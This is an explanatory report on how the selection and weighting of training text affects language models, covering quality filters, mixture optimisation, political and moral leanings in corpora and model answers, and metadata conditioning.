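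Style also affects the scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Average scores rose on all three educational filters they tested, with FineWeb-Edu's going from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the filter, 5% to just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rewritten pages may have been easier to learn from, which would justify a higher score. But human raters scored a set of 100 pages 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the usual gap may be smaller.

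### Setting the mixture by experiment

A developer can compare whole mixtures of text, instead of judging documents one by one, by training a model on each mixture and seeing which model is best. Training a full-sized model on each would cost too much, so researchers train very small ones and assume that the mixtures rank in roughly the same order at any model size.

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) started with 17 sources. The researchers trained 512 tiny models on a billion tokens each, giving the sources different random weights for each model, and measured how well each model predicted a held-out set of web pages. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its mixture. The formula could assess a million new mixtures in under ten seconds, and the researchers averaged the best 100. A billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture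 did better than 64 models of the same size trained on other mixtures. Training all the tiny models took about 2% of the computation needed for one of the larger ones.

The experiment also showed that measurement can correct developers' assumptions about sources. General web text had the strongest link with good test results, ahead of Wikipedia, which developers since GPT-3 had given extra weight because of its reputation.

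The Allen Institute chose Olmo 3's mixture with a later version of this method, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe. For web pages divided into 24 topics, it works like this:

1. Train at least 75 models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens and a different mixture. (The rule is three times one more than the number of topics.)
2. Give every model 52 tests in mathematics, programming and common-sense question answering, and record how much probability it assigns to the correct answers.
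3. For each test, fit the formula c + exp(a₁p₁ + … + a₂₄p₂₄) to the errors. Here p₁ to p₂₄ are the weights of the topics, and c and the a's are numbers chosen to match the results. A topic with a negative a reduces the error.
4. Find the weights that give the lowest average predicted error over all 52 tests, with a penalty for moving far from the topics' natural proportions and a limit on how often any text repeats.

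In a trial with 64 groups of text, mixtures chosen this way improved average results by about 12% over proportional sampling. The best mixture reached the same performance with a third of the training.

### How the tests determine the mixture

The result of the calculation in step 4 depends on which tests go into the average, even if the books and what the model learns from them stay the same. Suppose there are only two sources, textbooks with weight p and novels with weight 1 − p. The error is 1 + exp(−2p) on a science test and 1 + exp(−2(1 − p)) on a storytelling test, so textbooks help only with science and novels only with storytelling. With one test of each kind, the best mixture is half textbooks and half novels. With three science tests for every storytelling test, the best mixture is 77% textbooks, and with eight it is 100%.

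Wettig and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They optimised the mixture of web pages for MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and separately for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They also optimised it for the average of the two scores. Each page has one topic and one format, and the table shows the shares for topics and formats separately.

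| | Original web pages | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Topic* | | | | |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| *Format* | | | | |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

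Changing the test multiplied the share of science and technology by eleven. The share of tutorials is probably large for HellaSwag because many of its questions come from the how-to website WikiHow. Literature lost more than half of its share in every case because it does little to raise scores on either test.

When the researchers trained larger models on these mixtures, each model did better on the benchmark used to choose its mixture. The MMLU mixture raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 33.2% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 54.1%. The HellaSwag mixture raised the HellaSwag score to 61.4% and left the MMLU score about the same. The researchers conclude that "data quality" depends on the choice of tasks.

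Similarly, when Chen, Murray and colleagues allowed more repetition, the weight of pages on software development rose and that of literature fell. Literature had apparently received much of its weight because text that helped more with the 52 tests was in short supply.

Even with many tests, somebody still has to decide how much each one counts. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a ByteDance method that adjusts the mixture during training with three aims: a large total improvement, similar improvement on every test, and a varied mixture. The researchers gave all three a coefficient of 1 "to assign equal importance", which is as much a preference as any other weighting. In their survey of the field, Chen, Miao and colleagues define the best mixture as the one with the lowest error on a chosen evaluation set, and they list poor transfer from one such set to another among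 the field's main problems.

### What a measured gain is worth

When a model is meant for a stated task, such as helping with homework, better test results on that task are a good reason to prefer one corpus to another, as they were for the psychologists who tested word counts against response times. Some text is also bad for almost any purpose. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, reports that training on text rejected during filtering gave the worst results on German tests.

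The gains also extend beyond the tests a developer targets. When Wettig and colleagues combined the best topics and formats for MMLU and HellaSwag, the average score over nine tests rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. Scores rose on six of the seven tests they had not targeted and fell by 0.6 points on the other. Adding the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average to 56.2%. This is fairly strong evidence that the method finds text with some general value for answering questions.

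All nine are multiple-choice tests in English, though, and a model that improves on them can get worse at other tasks. The researchers also measured perplexity on ordinary web pages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised it from 12.1 to 14.7. A model trained on the filtered text was better at exams but worse at predicting what people usually write online. That suits a homework helper but may not suit a program that has to understand customers' complaints.

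High benchmark scores can also be misleading. *Gaperon* hid test questions in a large collection of web pages and checked where four filters ranked them. The filters that made training most efficient also tended to rank the test questions highest. A strict filter may therefore let more leaked test questions into the corpus, and a model that has memorized them will look more capable than it is.

A developer who wants her model to be funny or to comfort people could add tests of humour and consolation. These are harder to write than maths tests because people disagree about whether a joke is funny. She would have to decide whose judgment to use, and until she does, choosing text by benchmark score will keep shifting weight from comic novels to pages that help with algebra.

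## How the mixture shows in a model's answers

Benchmarks measure how often a model answers correctly, so they are little help in judging whether the choice of training text affects the opinions in its answers. Researchers have studied this most closely for politics, where there are already questionnaires that place people on a scale from left to right. Models trained on more left-leaning than right-leaning text do tend to give left-leaning answers, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the mixture.

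### Political text in training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three open models whose training corpora do not overlap. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 Mix, Falcon2 on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and Pythia on the Pile, which combines web pages with books, scientific papers and court opinions. The researchers drew about 500,000 documents at random from Dolma 3 Mix and up to about 200,000 from each of the other pretraining corpora, leaving out computer code, mathematics and text in other languages. They also examined two sets of Olmo 3's post-training data, one of example conversations and one of paired answers marked as better and worse.

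Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both centrist text and text unrelated to politics. The instructions defined left and right by American party politics, so "death tax" was a sign of the right and "estate tax" a sign of the left. If only one model chose a side, the document got that model's label, and if they chose opposite sides, it got Gemma's.

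| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino (Olmo 3, midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 paired answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

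On average, about 5% of the documents in the first four rows had a political leaning, compared with 2.5% of the post-training data. However, the political text in the post-training data is more one-sided.

The labels contain many errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the two models together identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 web documents, they identified 81% and 89%. Since they missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, the true left-to-right ratios are probably higher. Correcting only for the missed documents would raise the ratio for Dolma 3 Mix from 1.8 to between 1.9 and 2.2. The models also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. That rate must be far lower for ordinary web pages, since only 6% of Dolma 3 Mix got a political label at all, but some of those labels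 will be mistakes.

As another check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 of the most visited American news sites. In Dolma 3 Mix, 85% of the matching documents came from left-leaning sites. But 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### Comparing the text with the answers

The researchers measured the opinions in the models' answers using 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, websites that help people find the party closest to their own views. The statements came from seven European countries and covered eight issues, such as migration and the environment. For example, agreeing that all parents should get free childcare for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state.

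A model's answer can depend on small details of wording, so the researchers wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and ran each combination 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers to score each model on each issue from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour).

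The training text got scores on the same scale. A third language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the score is

(S − O) / (S + O)

In the sample from RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, which gives −0.09.

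The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's scores rose and fell exactly in line with the text's. Olmo 3's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those of Dolma 3 Mix after pretraining, and 0.96 with those of the example conversations after the first stage of post-training. Pythia, which often failed to give a usable answer, had a correlation of 0.66 with the Pile, which could be due to chance because there were so few issues.

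Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. Ceron and colleagues stress that they found an association, and that this does not show that changing the data would change the answers in proportion. The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easier to get. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Any consistently left-leaning model would score high on the first group and low on the second, so it would correlate well with almost any left-leaning corpus, including one it was not trained on.

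All the corpora in the study lean the same way. The four used before post-training correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's answers would probably match Dolma 3 Mix nearly as well as they match Falcon2's own training text. It is therefore hard to attribute the match to any particular mixture.

The most useful result for a developer may be that these corpora leaned in the same direction on all eight issues, even though their builders used different sources and filters. The strength of the lean varied, especially on free markets and international cooperation. Of the documents that took a side, 62% leaned left in Dolmino and 72% in the Pile. Ordinary curation therefore seems to change the political balance only a little.

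A developer could easily make the two sides equal by removing 43% of the left-leaning documents from Dolma 3 Mix, which is less than 2% of the corpus. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend this. They point out that giving all opinions an equal chance could extend to defenses of Nazism.

### Training models on partisan text

Experiments can show whether training text changes a model's answers. In an early experiment, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three collections came from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. The researchers first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful.

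They then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements that scores social and economic views from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences instead of writing freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "oppose" in a gap.

Left-leaning text generally moved the scores left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Most of the shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. The kind of source also mattered, as Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text changed it by 0.64.

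Feng and colleagues also noticed that BERT and related models gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT models. They suggest that BERT's developers relied more on books, and that older books are less liberal than the modern web. This explanation doesn't fit very well, since BookCorpus, the book collection used to train BERT, consists of self-published ebooks.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a finished chat model. One copy's training data was 7.6 million tokens that included articles from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and the other's was 6.8 million that included *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. Each copy's test results moved toward the political leaning of its magazines. Both sets also contained AI-written answers to political questions, so the magazines may have contributed little to the change.

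Training text can shift a model's answers on subjects the text never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in dry academic prose, once from the right and once from the left. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked about criminal justice, the environment and other subjects the training examples didn't cover. An AI judge scored the answers, and most had moved in the same political direction as the economics answers used in training. A multiple-choice version without a judge gave a similar pattern.

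When asked neutrally worded questions about social groups, such as "What do you think about Black people?", the copy trained on right-wing economics produced extreme content in 28% of its answers, compared with none of the original model's. The copy trained on left-wing economics defended political violence when asked to make the best case for revolution. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, shifted the model's other answers to the left 90% as far as training on the left-wing economics set did.

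The effect was weaker in other conditions. On Gemma 3, a smaller model, the average shift to the right was about a fifth as large, and the shift to the left about half as large. Scores on an established survey benchmark changed only slightly. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary training data, the left-trained copy kept about half of its shift, while the right-trained copy still differed significantly on only two of ten subjects.

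As with the experiments on junk tweets and Chinese state media, the effects might be much smaller if the same text were a tiny part of a large corpus. But the economics result is a reason not to rely too much on counts of political documents. An article about pricing strategy would probably count as neutral in Ceron's study, but it may still contain hints about its writer's politics.

### Pretraining or post-training

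If a model's political lean came entirely from post-training, changing the mixture of tweets and newspapers in its pretraining data would not affect that lean. Many studies have therefore compared finished chat models with base models, which have only been through pretraining.

Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families came out near the centre, but so did answers picked at random. The base models gave no valid answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models. When Rozado checked the software that interpreted the answers, its interpretations matched his own in 93% of cases for chat models but only 56% for base models. He calls the base model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

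Later studies mostly agree that post-training adds to the lean, but disagree on whether it creates all of it. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models were close to zero on its measure of political bias, and that the versions trained to follow instructions were clearly to the left of them. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared how favourably three base models and their chat versions described Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the base models favoured Biden by 0.127 points and the chat versions by 0.184, so about two thirds of the gap was there before post-training. On questions about the negative side of each man's policies, the figures were 0.012 and 0.117, so almost none of the gap was there before.

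Post-training could plausibly produce a political lean without anybody intending it. Developers often train the main model to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that openly available reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to matching right-leaning ones. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of post-training, such as avoiding harm, overlap with left-leaning principles.

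The clearest evidence for the effect of post-training concerns countries instead of parties. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked seven base models and their chat versions which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model was close to neutral about China, although it was trained on a lot of Chinese text. The chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

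Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from the developer's country. A result at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is much less certain than the change in Qwen. Bladon and Bent also accept that their multiple-choice questions may not reveal every bias in the base models.

A score near the centre is weak evidence that a base model has no political lean. The model may give strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing answers that cancel out in the score. Rozado interprets his base model results this way. Even finished models can combine strong left-wing and right-wing positions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 finished models with American legislators, judges and voters. A model that looked moderate overall might be to the left of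 strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

Two studies suggest that the effects of pretraining last. One of them, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), compared a base model with its instruction-trained version and concluded that instruction training left the partisan structure inside the model intact. But amplifying that structure sometimes produced left-leaning text where the researchers expected right-leaning text, so their understanding of the structure is incomplete.

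The other study, *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026), covers non-political choices. It gave models each request, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times, then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as decorating a birthday invitation. After the first stage of post-training, Olmo 3 always picked the monarch butterfly when asked directly, and did so in 93% of the situations. Asked for a random number, it picked 42 in 73% of direct requests but in only 13% of the situations.

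| Share of 4,442 requests | After pretraining | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite answer survives a new situation | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| Favourite answer depends on the wording | 8.0% | 38.9% |

Most of the lasting favourites were therefore about as common before post-training as after it, while post-training multiplied the ones that depended on wording. If political answers behave the same way, which this study did not test, post-training would have a large effect on a questionnaire with fixed wording and a smaller one on what people see in varied conversations.

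The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to give identical post-training to base models trained on different mixtures. Feng and colleagues did this on a small scale, training copies of RoBERTa on different partisan text and then training them all on the same examples of hate speech and misinformation. The copies were about equally accurate overall, but their mistakes differed depending on which group a post attacked or which outlet a claim came from. The earlier text still had an effect after the later training, at least in a small model with a narrow task.

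Post-training probably has more influence than the mixture weights on the political opinions users see. It uses far less text, but all of that text trains the model in how to answer. The mixture affects which opinions and arguments the model has learned before post-training starts.

### Learning each source separately

Mixture weights may also matter less than they seem to. A language model bases each prediction on the text so far, so it doesn't have to learn one average voice. If a passage begins like a Reddit post, the best prediction is whatever Reddit users tend to write next, and the share of newspapers in the corpus hardly matters.

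Probability theory shows how this would work for an ideal model that had learned every source perfectly. After reading a prompt, the model should treat the chance that the text comes from a given source as proportional to

mixture weight × probability of the prompt in that source

Suppose a corpus contains only newspapers, where 30% of opinions about a new tax are favourable, and a forum, where 80% are. The table shows how often the model's continuation should favour the tax.

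| Clues in the prompt | Forum is 10% of the corpus | Forum is 50% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 55% |
| Wording 50 times as likely on the forum | 72% | 79% |
| Wording 1,000 times as likely on the forum | 80% | 80% |

With no clues, making the forum five times as large adds 20 points. In the middle row, a forum with a 10% weight scores 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the newspapers score 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The forum's chance is therefore 5 / 5.9, or 85%, so its smaller weight matters much less. With strong clues, the weights make almost no difference.

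Real models can do something like this. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, invented 32 related grammars and trained small models on sentences from all of them. By examining a model's internal activity, the researchers could often tell which grammar a sentence followed, even though the training text had no grammar labels.

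A developer can make this easier by labelling each document with its source, a method called metadata conditioning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on ten tests as one trained in the usual way on 50% more text.

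The addresses also let users steer the model's answers. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before the question, compared with 53.6% for the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model less likely to produce toxic text. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, which suggests that addresses help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

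It is less clear which labels are useful. Gao and colleagues had some success with topic labels that a language model assigned, but *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that only web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference.

Labels can also worsen a model's answers when a prompt is short. In Higuchi's experiment, models trained without labels completed 81% of sentences grammatically after five tokens. Models that had seen full labels for half of their training sentences completed none grammatically, apparently because they had relied on the labels instead of learning to identify a grammar from so little text. After 25 tokens the two kinds of model did about equally well, and models with partial labels did somewhat better than both.

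Finished chat models still answer differently depending on the kind of text they are writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between countries, for instance on which has "better vibes", while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of the comparisons, and had far more effect than rephrasing the question. The researchers did not trace these differences to training sources, so the choices a model makes when writing a Reddit post may partly reflect what people outside Reddit write about it.

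### Default voices and rare sources

The weights have the most influence when the prompt has the fewest clues, as in the first row of the table about the tax. Someone who types "Is rent control a good idea?" has not said whether she wants an economist's, a tenant's or a newspaper columnist's answer. A base model would answer like whichever kinds of writer were most common in its corpus.

In a chatbot, post-training also changes this default. In the experiment with countries, all five models favoured richer countries more when given no task than they did on average across the other tasks, and less when writing a video script. A developer therefore can't work out a chatbot's default opinions from the mixture weights alone.

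The weights also affect how well a model learns rare sources. The tax calculation depended on the model having already learned how forum users write, but a forum with 10 million tokens would supply fewer than two of every million tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Naming the forum in a prompt cannot bring out opinions or expressions that the model never learned. GPT-4 had similar trouble filling in names from novels that people seldom quote online.

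Raising the weight of a source as large as the web crawl from 60% to 70% would probably change little except the model's default voice. Training four times instead of once on a small collection, such as nurses' forum posts or Icelandic newspapers, could make a much bigger difference to what users can get from the model, while hardly affecting the rest of the mixture.

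## Learning moral views from text

People constantly praise, blame and advise one another in writing, so a language model also picks up moral views from its training corpus. Post-training changes those views, as it does political ones, but the developer still has to decide whether the moral part of the corpus should capture what people have written about morality, what people now believe, or what is right.

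A sample can be unbiased as a measure of surviving texts and still be far off as a measure of current opinion. Suppose 10,000 surviving texts discuss whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Of the 8,000 written before 1950, 20% approve. Of the 2,000 later texts, 90% approve. A random sample will on average show 34% approval (1,600 + 1,800 out of 10,000), which matches the full set of texts. But if 95% of adults now approve, the sample's estimate of current opinion is 61 points too low.

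Using only recent texts would help, but people mostly argue in print about what they still disagree on. Hardly anyone now publishes an essay to prove that slavery is wrong, while nineteenth-century writers argued both sides at length. A count of arguments could therefore miss the moral beliefs that people now hold most firmly.

We can't tell from either the 34% or the 95% whether the woman is doing anything wrong. We need moral reasons for that, such as whether her job harms anyone and whether the decision is hers to make. Relativists, who think that right and wrong depend on what a society accepts, might say that the 95% is enough to answer the question for that society. But even they have no reason to care about the 34%, because it mixes the opinions of several generations, weighted by how much each one wrote and how much of that writing survived.

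The same output can be a success or a failure depending on the aim. *Wieszcz-XIX*, the project on old Polish text, treats its model's antisemitic passage as evidence that the model has learned the writing of the period, but the passage is appalling as moral guidance. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that a model trained on classical Chinese text likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, and recommends the model only for research.

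### The Moral Choice Machine

*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure the moral views in a collection of text. It used a sentence encoder, a program that turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, on a scale from −1 to 1.

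To score an action such as killing people, the researchers put it into a question, "Should I kill people?", and compared the question with two answers:

score = similarity to "Yes, I should" − similarity to "No, I should not"

If the similarities were 0.45 for yes and 0.50 for no, the score would be −0.05. The final score was the average over ten forms of question, including "Is it okay to" and "Is it polite to". With the original encoder, greeting a friend scored 0.036, killing time 0.009 and killing people −0.047.

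They then retrained the encoder on different collections: books from the British Library, Reuters news from three periods, and a combined set of religious books and 193 national constitutions. The table shows how some of the 125 actions they tested ranked, with 1 as the most approved.

| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions |
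|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94 | 19 | 27 | 11 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123 | 115 | 125 | 96 |
| Steal money | 103 | 104 | 112 | 102 | 122 | 101 | 110 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 |
| Be moral | 19 | 32 | 113 | 27 | 68 | 53 | 121 |

Some of the differences make sense. Going to church ranked highest in the religious texts and constitutions, and going to work and to school rose to second and third place in the latest news. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints" of people's moral choices.

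"Accurate" is too strong a word for the historical results. In the eighteenth-century books, the most approved action was divorcing a rich wife, at a time when divorce in England usually required an act of Parliament. In the oldest books, torturing a friend ranked third and drinking water ranked near the bottom. In the religious texts and constitutions, being moral ranked only a few places above being an evil person.

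The method measures how closely phrases resemble each other, which is only loosely connected to what writers approve of. Schramowski and colleagues report that "harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. The encoder had also learned from modern websites before they retrained it. The word "divorce" never appears in the 1987 news, so the low rank for divorcing one's wife in that column can't come from what reporters wrote about divorce.

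### Models of past centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used full language models to study how moral views change. They worry that chatbots will reinforce present values, including mistakes nobody has noticed yet, and want models to learn from how people corrected earlier mistakes such as slavery.

"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, divided by century. For each of the nine centuries, it continues the pretraining of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. The paper measures each model's values with 5,104 questions and reduces the answers to 19 numbers, such as how likely the model is to put one moral rule ahead of another.

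Qiu and colleagues then used these models of people in three tests of a separate AI system, which learned from the answers of each century's model in turn. One tested whether the system could keep up with changing values, and another whether it could anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the system's answers also influenced the models, as a chatbot's answers might influence its users. The researchers compared systems that only learned each century's preferences with systems that also projected the trend forward. In the test of anticipation, the best projection method did better than learning without projection under one standard training technique, but worse under another. The researchers call these results exploratory.

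Legal documents make up about 69% of the characters in the mixture (1.75 million documents averaging 15,146 characters each), and nearly all the text is in English. Qiu and colleagues also concede that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from a vast amount of modern text.

Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but in the test of anticipation a system scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries. If values became worse for a century, a system that resisted the change could lose points. The test therefore measures how well a system predicts later opinion, which is the same as predicting moral progress only if later opinion is better.

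Models trained from scratch on old text do not start with knowledge from modern text. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring how predictable descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 were to different models. For TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, events after that year were less predictable than earlier ones, while for a modern Llama model predictability changed little over time.

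Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared the moral judgments of talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences about subjects such as contraception, spanking and the death penalty, and had each model complete every sentence 25 times. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the 12. Talkie's answers defended spanking and described interracial marriage as unsuccessful. The researchers chose contested subjects, so the models' answers may differ less on moral questions in general.

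Training on old text clearly gives a model different moral views, but it is less clear that people at the time held those views. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls also date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have changed between talkie's cut-off and the polls. *Chronologic* raises a more general doubt about whether a model of texts is also a model of the minds that wrote them.

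Users can easily overlook this difference. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who had talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other group. Yakura and colleagues present this as a correction, because people tend to think that past generations were more moral than they were. But they stress that talkie extends what people wrote and preserved, and does not represent what "people in 1930" believed. Some participants may have drawn conclusions about a whole generation from the people whose writing got into print.

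### Frequency and moral authority

A developer who wants current opinion can ask people directly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. They trained it on a large collection of moral judgements by ordinary people. According to *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), they wanted to put into practice a "decision procedure" for ethics proposed by the philosopher John Rawls.

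Talat and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Delphi can only approximate the judgements of the people whose answers it learned from. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) quotes their main objection, that the average of moral judgements often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". Talat and colleagues also object that a model cannot be held accountable for its decisions, and that some of Delphi's training examples were not moral judgements.

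The objection about averages applies to any corpus, because training rewards a model for predicting what people say, whether or not they are right. If 80% of writers in a slave-owning society defend slavery, a model whose output defends it 80% of the time matches its corpus on this question, but that accuracy gives us no reason to think slavery is permissible.

Common opinion could be evidence of what is right, even though it does not make anything right. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance. Widely shared opinion is therefore strong evidence if people judge independently and better than chance, and misleading if they usually get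 that kind of question wrong.

We cannot check how often people are right about morality, as we can with weather forecasters, but we can look at the conditions in which they judge. Rawls wanted to start from considered judgements, made by reasonable people who have looked carefully into the facts and do not stand to gain from the answer. A planter who defends slavery in a newspaper fails this test because he profits from slavery, which we can see without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

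Widely shared, considered opinion is some evidence of what is right, especially if people with different interests agree. How often a view appears in a corpus is much weaker evidence, because the count includes angry posts, paid advocacy and copies of other people's opinions. Agreement between corpora can also be misleading. Stealing money ranked between 101 and 122 in all seven of the Moral Choice Machine's collections, which span five centuries. Schramowski and colleagues started from the same modern encoder each time, so some of that agreement may come from the encoder.

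### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers would improve on actual opinion by asking what people would want if they knew more. Their theories are about what is good for a person, and none of the philosophers discussed here was writing about a corpus. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong forum post co-written by the user crazy88, traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. It gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. Drinking it would be bad for her, and she would not want to if she knew the facts.

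A fully informed person, though, would not need to look up when a film starts, while an ordinary person who wants to see it would. Many versions of the theory are therefore based on what a person would advise her actual self to want if she were fully informed. In 1986 Peter Railton required this adviser to be "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the adviser could not judge some lives without living them, and that living one can prevent her from experiencing another with an open mind. A woman who spends twenty years in a convent and then twenty as a gambler will experience gambling differently from someone who gambles first. Five lives can be lived in 120 different orders.

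Giving the adviser amnesia after each life would remove the effect of the order in which she lives them, but she must eventually remember every life to compare them. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive her mad. He also pointed out that her outlook changes over time, so she would give different advice at different times. After experiencing far better lives, she might also decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

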